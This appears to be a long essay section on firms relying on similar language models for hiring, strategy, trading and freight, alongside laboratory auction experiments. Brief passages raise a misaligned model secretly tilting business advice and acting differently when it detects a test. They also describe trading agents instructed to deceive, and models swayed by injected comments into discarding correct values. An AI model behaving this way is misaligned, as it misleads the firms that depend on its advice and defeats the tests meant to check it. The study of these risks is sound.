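The share of job applicants who get no interview depends on how similar the firms' models are. Suppose 20 firms with the same job description each interview the top quarter of applicants. If their rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. In a simulation where each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none, so using different models helped a great deal but did not make the firms' decisions independent. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would have rejected.

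In another simulation, where each firm hired one person, the firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model. They made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. This result qualifies Kleinberg and Raghavan's warning about monoculture.

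Different models can also give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had pairs of people and pairs of different models answer the same questions separately. The models gave the same answer far more often than the people, who matched only 14% of the time. But almost every pair of models matched less often when they were rewarded for giving different answers. A manager might therefore get more original advice by telling the model that she wants to do something her competitors are not doing.

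Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's list of ten ideas for fitness products looks inventive, but the same kinds of product keep coming back when someone asks again in a hundred fresh sessions. A firm that asks once sees only its own list and cannot know that 99 other firms have received similar ones.

*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) concludes that firms using different models may get fundamentally different advice about whose interests to put first, such as those of shareholders or employees. In that study, describing an organisation's culture to a model also changed its answers substantially. In the tests by Levina and her co-authors, company descriptions hardly changed the strategic advice, possibly because the model has to infer which strategy fits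 a business, whereas a description of a firm's culture directly indicates which values to favour.

Models can also fail for similar reasons while giving different advice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared commercial recommendations from different providers' models and found that they differed. When two models both failed, however, they failed at the same stage of producing the answer 95% of the time. Models that fail at the same stage can still give different bad recommendations, and two firms that follow different bad recommendations can still gain or lose ground on each other.

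### How far firms follow the advice

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI. More than two-thirds of top executives used it regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all.

Hours of use are a poor measure of influence, because an executive could spend those 90 minutes tidying up emails or spend five of them asking whether to build a factory. Advice can also reach a chief executive indirectly, through a consultant or junior employee who asked a model and passed on the answer.

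The best evidence of what happens when firms take the advice comes from a field trial in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports the results, and the researchers also describe the trial in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses, such as car washes and food stalls. A random half could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything they liked over WhatsApp, and the other half got an online training guide.

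On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference to sales or profits. But owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it, while those who had been doing well may have gained about 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, some of it generic, such as lowering prices or spending more on advertising. The weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic advice, while the stronger ones picked out suggestions that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

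Price cuts can easily reduce profit. An owner who buys goods for 70 shillings and sells them for 100 makes 30 shillings on each. If she cuts the price to 90, she makes only 20, so she has to sell 50% more to earn the same profit.

If the owners' results differed because of their own judgement, firms with the same adviser can make different decisions. The owners who ignored the generic advice earned more than those who followed it, and market selection can favour the firms that earn more. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that a shared adviser will produce a shared bias. But the adviser was a 2023 model, and most of the owners had never used anything like it. Managers may follow a newer model more readily if it sounds more persuasive and has usually been right before.

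The researchers could also compare owners who had the adviser with owners who did not, which would be impossible if everyone used the same model. An owner who cut her prices in the trial could at least take customers from rivals who kept theirs. If a model had told every shop in the street to cut prices, none would have won many customers from the others. The owners would probably have lost more than the trial suggests, although their customers would have paid less.

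More trials are under way. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, are giving half of a group of Kampala entrepreneurs a language model designed to help them understand their customers. Cirera et al. (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plan a final survey in 2027.

Firms may also pick up one another's habits by reading about them. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a trial in which researchers told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy. The advice came from researchers rather than an AI, but the trial suggests that managers respond to examples of what other firms are doing. A language model trained on the same examples could pass them on to many more managers.

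### Advice that someone tilts on purpose

The preferences described so far are probably accidents of training. A company that sells a model could also bias the model's advice on purpose, perhaps to favour its own products or a sponsor's. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also bias its advice on purpose.

A small bias in a model's advice could be worth a lot to whoever controls it. Suppose 1,000 firms each spend £1 million a year on software and follow a model's buying advice. If the model steers 2% of that spending to its provider's products, the provider gains £20 million in sales. If those products are 10% worse value than the alternatives, each firm loses £2,000 a year, which it is unlikely to notice.

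It matters more whether all competitors get the same tilt. Suppose tilted advice adds £1 to the cost of each unit in the four-firm industry. If all four firms follow it, each earns £139 instead of £144, and none falls behind the others. If only two follow it, they earn £130 each while the other two earn £154. The owners of the two firms that followed the advice would then have good reason to ask what the others were doing differently.

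A provider that wants its bias to go unnoticed therefore has a reason to keep it small and apply it to every client. It also needs to advise most of the industry. If it steers its clients towards its own products, other providers' clients won't share the loss, and competition may punish the bias. This would be much less of a problem for RealPage, given its share of the market for rent-pricing software, than for one of several providers of general advice. An accidental bias that all providers' models learned from the same text could be harder for competition to remove than one provider's deliberate bias.

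Outsiders can influence what language models recommend. Chu and Hou found that authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, helped a lesser-known skincare brand about as much as an extra 0.17 points in its customer rating, though the effect differed across the three models. When every brand used the tactic, the benefit to each almost vanished, but a brand that did not use it got no recommendations. Sellers could therefore feel forced to keep using a tactic that barely helps any of them.

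Models can also give skewed advice without anyone writing a misleading product description. Trabelsi and colleagues cite research finding that models favour some sources over others even when the content is identical, and that a model's underlying preferences can influence its advice. These findings make a deliberate tilt technically plausible, but they don't show that any provider has secretly tilted its business advice, or that a misaligned model has done so by itself.

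Every AI company gains when people invest in AI, so this shared commercial interest could in principle tilt all the models towards AI without any agreement between their makers. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from years of enthusiastic writing about AI, which Trabelsi and colleagues suggest as one possible cause. Swapping job titles can't distinguish between these explanations, because the result would be the same under either. The strategy study counts slightly against a self-serving tilt, since the models preferred helping workers to replacing them, although both options involve buying AI.

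Testing a model directly is much easier than looking for the damage in a firm's accounts, where a small loss could take centuries to stand out from luck. Suppose two suppliers are equally good, and an untilted model would recommend each of them half the time. A tilted model recommends one of them 53% of the time. The standard deviation of a single answer is 0.5, so by the rule of two standard errors:

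questions needed = (2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 1,100

A tester could ask that many questions in an afternoon. To make sure the suppliers were equally good, she could invent two offers and swap the suppliers' names between them, much as Trabelsi and colleagues swapped job titles. If the model still preferred the same supplier after the swap, that preference would have to come from the name.

A name-swapping test would not catch a model that detected tests and tilted its advice only for real clients. It also cannot check advice that contains no name to swap, such as how many loaves to bake.

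## Experimental markets with people and with language models

A researcher who builds her own market knows the right answer in advance, such as how many loaves a bakery should bake, so she can see who gets it wrong and whether they lose money. If the losers then shrink or leave, the experiment also tests market selection. Auction experiments with people have tested selection this way. Most experiments with language models show only that the models behave alike, because models that do badly neither shrink nor leave.

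### Auctions in which losers go bankrupt

Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001) reviews more than fifteen years of laboratory auctions that test for the winner's curse. In the first experiment, published in 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, because the winners tended to be people who had guessed too high. However, a handful of extreme bids strongly affected this result, and the students could not learn from their losses or go broke.

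Kagel, Levin and their colleagues designed auctions that allowed for both. In each round, they draw the value of an item at random. Each bidder gets a private estimate, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of the true value. The highest bidder pays her bid and receives the value. Everyone then sees the true value and all the bids and estimates. Bidders start with some cash, and anyone whose balance falls below zero is bankrupt and may not bid again.

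The researchers can also calculate how much a bidder should allow for the winner's curse. If the bidder with the highest of n estimates wins, then:

average value of the item = her estimate − (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1) × the largest possible error

If estimates can be wrong by up to $12 and the highest one is $100, the item is worth $92.80 on average with four bidders and $91 with seven. The winner has to bid less than that to make a profit on average. A bidder who always bid $12 below her estimate could never lose money.

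| Bidders | Winner's average profit | Profit if everyone bid as theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, 4 bidders | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, 7 bidders | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Even after two or three practice rounds, only 17% of the beginners' auctions made a profit for the winner, and 41% of the beginners went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction industry made the same mistake in a similar experiment.

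The economists Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that subjects could lose no more than their starting cash, so a reckless bid was partly a gamble with the experimenters' money. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all their bidders had enough cash to make such gambles a bad idea. In another experiment, bidders agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands, and they overbid in much the same way.

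Bidders who came back for another session made money in small groups, but the same people lost money again in larger groups. They bid more when they had more rivals, though they should have bid less. They seem to have learned how much to lower their bids in a small auction without learning why. Very experienced bidders rarely paid more than an item was worth on average, but with seven bidders they still earned only about a fifth of the predicted profit, and most would have earned more by bidding less.

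### Who learned and who left

These auctions come close to Friedman's account of how losses remove bad decision-makers. A bidder who pays too much can't pass the cost on to customers, so she can go broke even if all her rivals make the same mistake. A bidder who is too cautious to win keeps her cash and outlasts those who overpay. The six bakeries, by contrast, can all recover the cost of their surplus bread through the price of the bread they sell.

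Experienced groups may bid better partly because market selection has removed their worst bidders, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement this explains. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2007), in *Selection bias, demographic effects and ability effects in common value auction experiments*, found that beginners with lower college admission test scores were more prone to the winner's curse, as were economics and business students. Bankruptcies removed some bidders during a session, and those who had earned little were less likely to return for the next one. Researchers who ignore this selection get misleading estimates of how much people learn.

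However, the next group of beginners overbids again. Bankruptcy improves the group that remains, but newcomers learn nothing from it. Similarly, the Austrian firms with few women closed early, but new firms with the same prejudices kept opening.

Kagel and Levin also ran auctions in which one bidder, picked at random each time, knew the exact value of the item. This bidder resembles a firm that has corrected a bias its rivals still have. Among beginners whose estimates could be off by up to $6, the informed bidder won only 5 of 17 auctions against three rivals and none of nine against six. On the items they won, the rivals lost an average of $1.68 in the smaller auctions and $3.68 in the larger ones. In the larger auctions, the informed bidder therefore ranked last by items won but avoided the rivals' losses. Since the informed bidder was picked anew each time, nobody could grow rich from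 the information. A firm that kept the advantage for years could wait for its rivals to run out of money, provided its owners tolerated having few or no orders in the meantime.

Information beyond a bidder's own estimate helped more directly. When the researchers announced the lowest estimate to everybody, the seller's revenue in the larger groups fell by $1.79 per auction. With competent bidders, revenue should have risen by $1.78, because the announcement makes them compete harder. It fell because the most optimistic bidders learned from the announcement that they had been too optimistic. A seller who profits from a shared mistake therefore has a reason to keep such information private.

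The mistake may also depend on how the problem is presented. In *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, Ngangoué and Schotter (2022) compared auctions in which bidders were unsure about a value with strategically equivalent ones in which they were unsure about a probability. Bidders overbid substantially only when the value was uncertain. A bias that everyone in a market shares may therefore disappear when the same decision is presented differently, without any competitor going bankrupt.

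Real companies may learn more slowly than laboratory subjects, who find out the true value of what they bid on within moments. Kagel and Levin report an anecdote from a geologist at a large oil company in Houston. The bidding department cut its bids so far below the geologists' estimates that the company won very few leases. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates.

### Copying the most profitable rival in the laboratory

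In oligopoly experiments, selection works through imitation instead of bankruptcy. In Vega Redondo's theory, firms that copy their most profitable rival drive profits to zero. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this in a 1999 experiment in which people chose the output of competing firms and were given different amounts of information. Subjects competed harder when they could see their rivals' output and profits, as the theory predicts, but less hard when they knew more about demand and costs, which left them with more profit.

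The information subjects have matters for a shared bias, because somebody who knows the demand and cost figures can calculate a good decision, while somebody who sees only her rivals' results can do little except copy the best of them. In the experiment, some subjects copied and others worked out their best reply. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nicolaas Vriend (2003) found that subjects in their own experiment were rather reluctant to imitate.

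The result also depends on how long the experiment runs. Daniel Friedman, Huck, Ryan Oprea and Simon Weidenholzer (2015) let groups of two or three people play for 1,200 periods, or a century if each period represents a month of business. Nobody told the subjects how output determined profit, and after each period they saw only what everyone had produced and earned. Within 50 periods, prices had fallen almost to cost, as the theory predicted. But output began to drop after about 100 periods, and by the end most of the competition had disappeared.

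None of these firms could fail or take over a rival's capacity. The experiments therefore test one part of Alchian's argument, that good results spread by copying, but can't show whether firms with poor results would have disappeared.

### Ten traders with little more knowledge than one

In a prediction market, traders buy claims that pay out if a particular answer is right, so a claim's price can serve as the market's estimate of how likely that answer is. The estimate tends to be good if different traders make different mistakes, because the mistakes then cancel out. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the market still produces good estimates when all the traders are language models.

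They gave ten copies of a small model from Meta $100 each and had them bet on 50 questions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded one after another and could see the current price. Two copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

effective number = number of agents ÷ (1 + (number of agents − 1) × error correlation)

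This gives about 1.4 for ten agents (10 ÷ 7.3) and still about 1.4 for a thousand, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.70. The market price indicated the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. That gap is within the margin of error, but ten traders with independent errors should have done clearly better than one. Markets with 40 copies were no more accurate than markets with five.

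Using different models made errors less correlated. In a test of four small models from different developers, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten traders whose errors have a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68.

These figures probably make language models look worse than they are. The correlation includes shared errors on questions that are hard for everybody. The researchers took their questions from a test built around popular misconceptions, so ten people would also tend to miss the same ones. The experiment had no human traders for comparison, so it can't show how much of the overlap is specific to language models.

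Begin and colleagues identified one cause of correlated errors. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and in a late stage they push it towards the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated highly. The study compared models before and after this stage. For a larger model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78% and the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. A firm choosing between the two versions would sensibly take the more accurate one, and so would its competitors, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring.

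Firms may be able to reduce this correlation without giving up the better model. When the researchers told each copy to play a different role, such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

Some of the markets included traders instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. With nine such traders and one honest one, the market got 59.6% of the answers right. When the same mix of agents debated the answers instead of trading, 44.0% were right. Having to pay for each bet seems to limit deliberate deception, although 59.6% is not much better than tossing a coin.

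This is the only one of the four language-model studies with a working form of market selection. Winnings carry over from one question to the next, so a trader who has been right can place larger bets. But no trader leaves, and among ten copies of the same model, the richest is probably just the luckiest. A better test would start with nine copies of a weak model and one copy of a strong model, and measure how quickly money moved to the strong one.

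### Traders who believe the same false story

Those markets mostly used small models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models behave more alike. Seven models each decided how much of a share to buy or sell in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remainder might be a reaction to recent price movements or to an analyst's opinion. If these remainders were independent, they would cancel out across many traders.

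The variations in the models' behavior did not cancel out, and they were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference, so two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from one company. The researchers calculated that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of this variation.

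The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because they come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs. The remaining part of a decision also may not be an error, since a recent price movement can be a good reason to trade. But Kim and colleagues had found the same link between accuracy and similar errors on multiple-choice questions, where the wrong answers were definitely errors.

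The next experiment simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were copies of a language model, which received a roughly accurate estimate of the true value, and the rest traded at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when a higher proportion of the traders were language models, which suggests that agreement among the models is useful when they have good information.

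In a further test, every trader read eight comments in each round saying that the estimate was 25–30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. A trader who believes the comments will put the value at $92 to $96 and sell instead of buying. With only language models in the market, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With harmless comments, all three models had always traded in the right direction.

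The comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily the models follow instructions. An experienced human trader might also believe eight commentators who all agreed. Still, the result shows how a shared source can be more dangerous than a shared model. The models had the right number but discarded it because everything else in their input contradicted it.

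A trader who ignored the comments would not necessarily have done better. The price in this market moves only when traders buy or sell, so if everyone else is selling, an early buyer has paper losses until the others start buying. Michael Burry had the same problem with his bets against mortgage securities. But the simulation can't show whether such a trader would eventually have won, because the researchers fixed the share of each kind of trader at the start and profits did not change it.

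### Paying models to be different

Firms sometimes gain by doing what their rivals are not doing, like the bakery that went back to plain loaves. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* measured how well language models give different answers from one another when they are rewarded for it. In the experiment, 301 people and 16 language models named things such as a city, a colour or a car manufacturer. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, and some were rewarded for giving a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer.

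| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models interpreted the task correctly. Their written reasoning included plans to avoid obvious answers and pick something obscure. But two copies of a model may settle on the same obscure answer, and two identical programs that contain no randomness always will, however well they reason. Partners that picked at random from a long list would rarely match. With 20 cities, they would match 5% of the time.

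When the researchers told the models to write out a long list and choose from it at random, the models gave the same answer as their copies less often. Models that reason at length before answering also did better than the others. But Google's Gemma model gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when that meant losing the reward.

If the results carry over to business, a baker who asks a model for an unusual product is less likely to get the same one as a rival if the rival uses a different model. At a 9% match rate, most pairs of bakeries would end up with different bread. But six bakeries form 15 pairs, so on average more than one pair would still match.

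Naming a city is very different from choosing a business strategy, and each model answered only once, without learning whether its answer had matched another. A bakery would find out within a week that a competitor was selling the same unusual loaf. The experiment measures how similar the models are and how much a reward changes that, but it includes no competition in which similar models could do worse than others.

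### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market that responded to language models' choices. Each of 50 companies had one load to send every day for 30 days. For each company, a language model ranked its top three carriers from a list of up to 20, based on their prices, customer ratings and size. The load went to the model's highest choice that still had room that day.

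On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier when given the same market. The choice was reasonable in itself, since in one typical run the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers. It became a mistake only because it was so common and no carrier had room for that many loads.

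Each day, carriers with more demand than capacity then raised their prices in proportion to the ratio of excess demand to capacity. A carrier with room for 50 tons raised its price by 10% if it received requests for 100 tons, and by 20% if it received requests for 150. In the typical run, the favourite reached the simulation's maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

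Across the first five runs, the three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79% to 42%, compared with 18% if the models had chosen at random. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved what the companies gained from shipping. In some later runs the three leading carriers kept more than 60%, so the market did not always undo the initial agreement.

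Ezaki and colleagues then changed the rules to see why the favourite lost business. When they made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost business more slowly but ended the month with about the same share. The loss came mainly from full lorries, because a company whose first choice had no room had to try another carrier. This also gave new carriers a chance. One reliable newcomer started with a very low rating from only four reviews, but it carried 81 loads and had a good rating by the end of the month.

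The models' choices of carrier ended up about equally concentrated whether the ratings came from customers, matched each carrier's true reliability, or never changed. However, reliability did not affect whether a load arrived, so the models lost nothing by misjudging it. Accurate ratings might matter much more in a market where unreliable carriers lost goods.

Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect either, because the models all favoured the same carrier. Giving them each carrier's remaining capacity for that day cut the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and doubled the companies' gains. The models then had information, before choosing, that the favourite was full, which they could not have got from agreeing about price and quality.

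Shorter lists also kept the models from concentrating on the same carriers, because different companies saw different carriers. With OpenAI's model, concentration rose sharply when the lists grew from 10 carriers to 15. The choices of Anthropic's model never became very concentrated at any list length, so the choice of model can matter even if mixing models does not help much.

The simulated companies were also more alike than real ones would be. All 50 used the same written instructions except for a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. Real firms have their own contracts and software, so they would probably agree less on the first day.

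The freight market corrected itself because each additional company that chose the favourite supplier made it fuller and more expensive for the others using it, and the models saw the higher prices the next morning. Bakers get no such signal when they all follow the handbook's rule, so a market can correct a shared preference for one supplier while leaving a wasteful rule in place.

Selection did not cause the correction either. No carrier entered or closed, and every company had one load to send each day, even after overpaying for a month. The simulation could test selection if the companies that shipped most cheaply won loads from the others, and if a few companies started with a better way of choosing.
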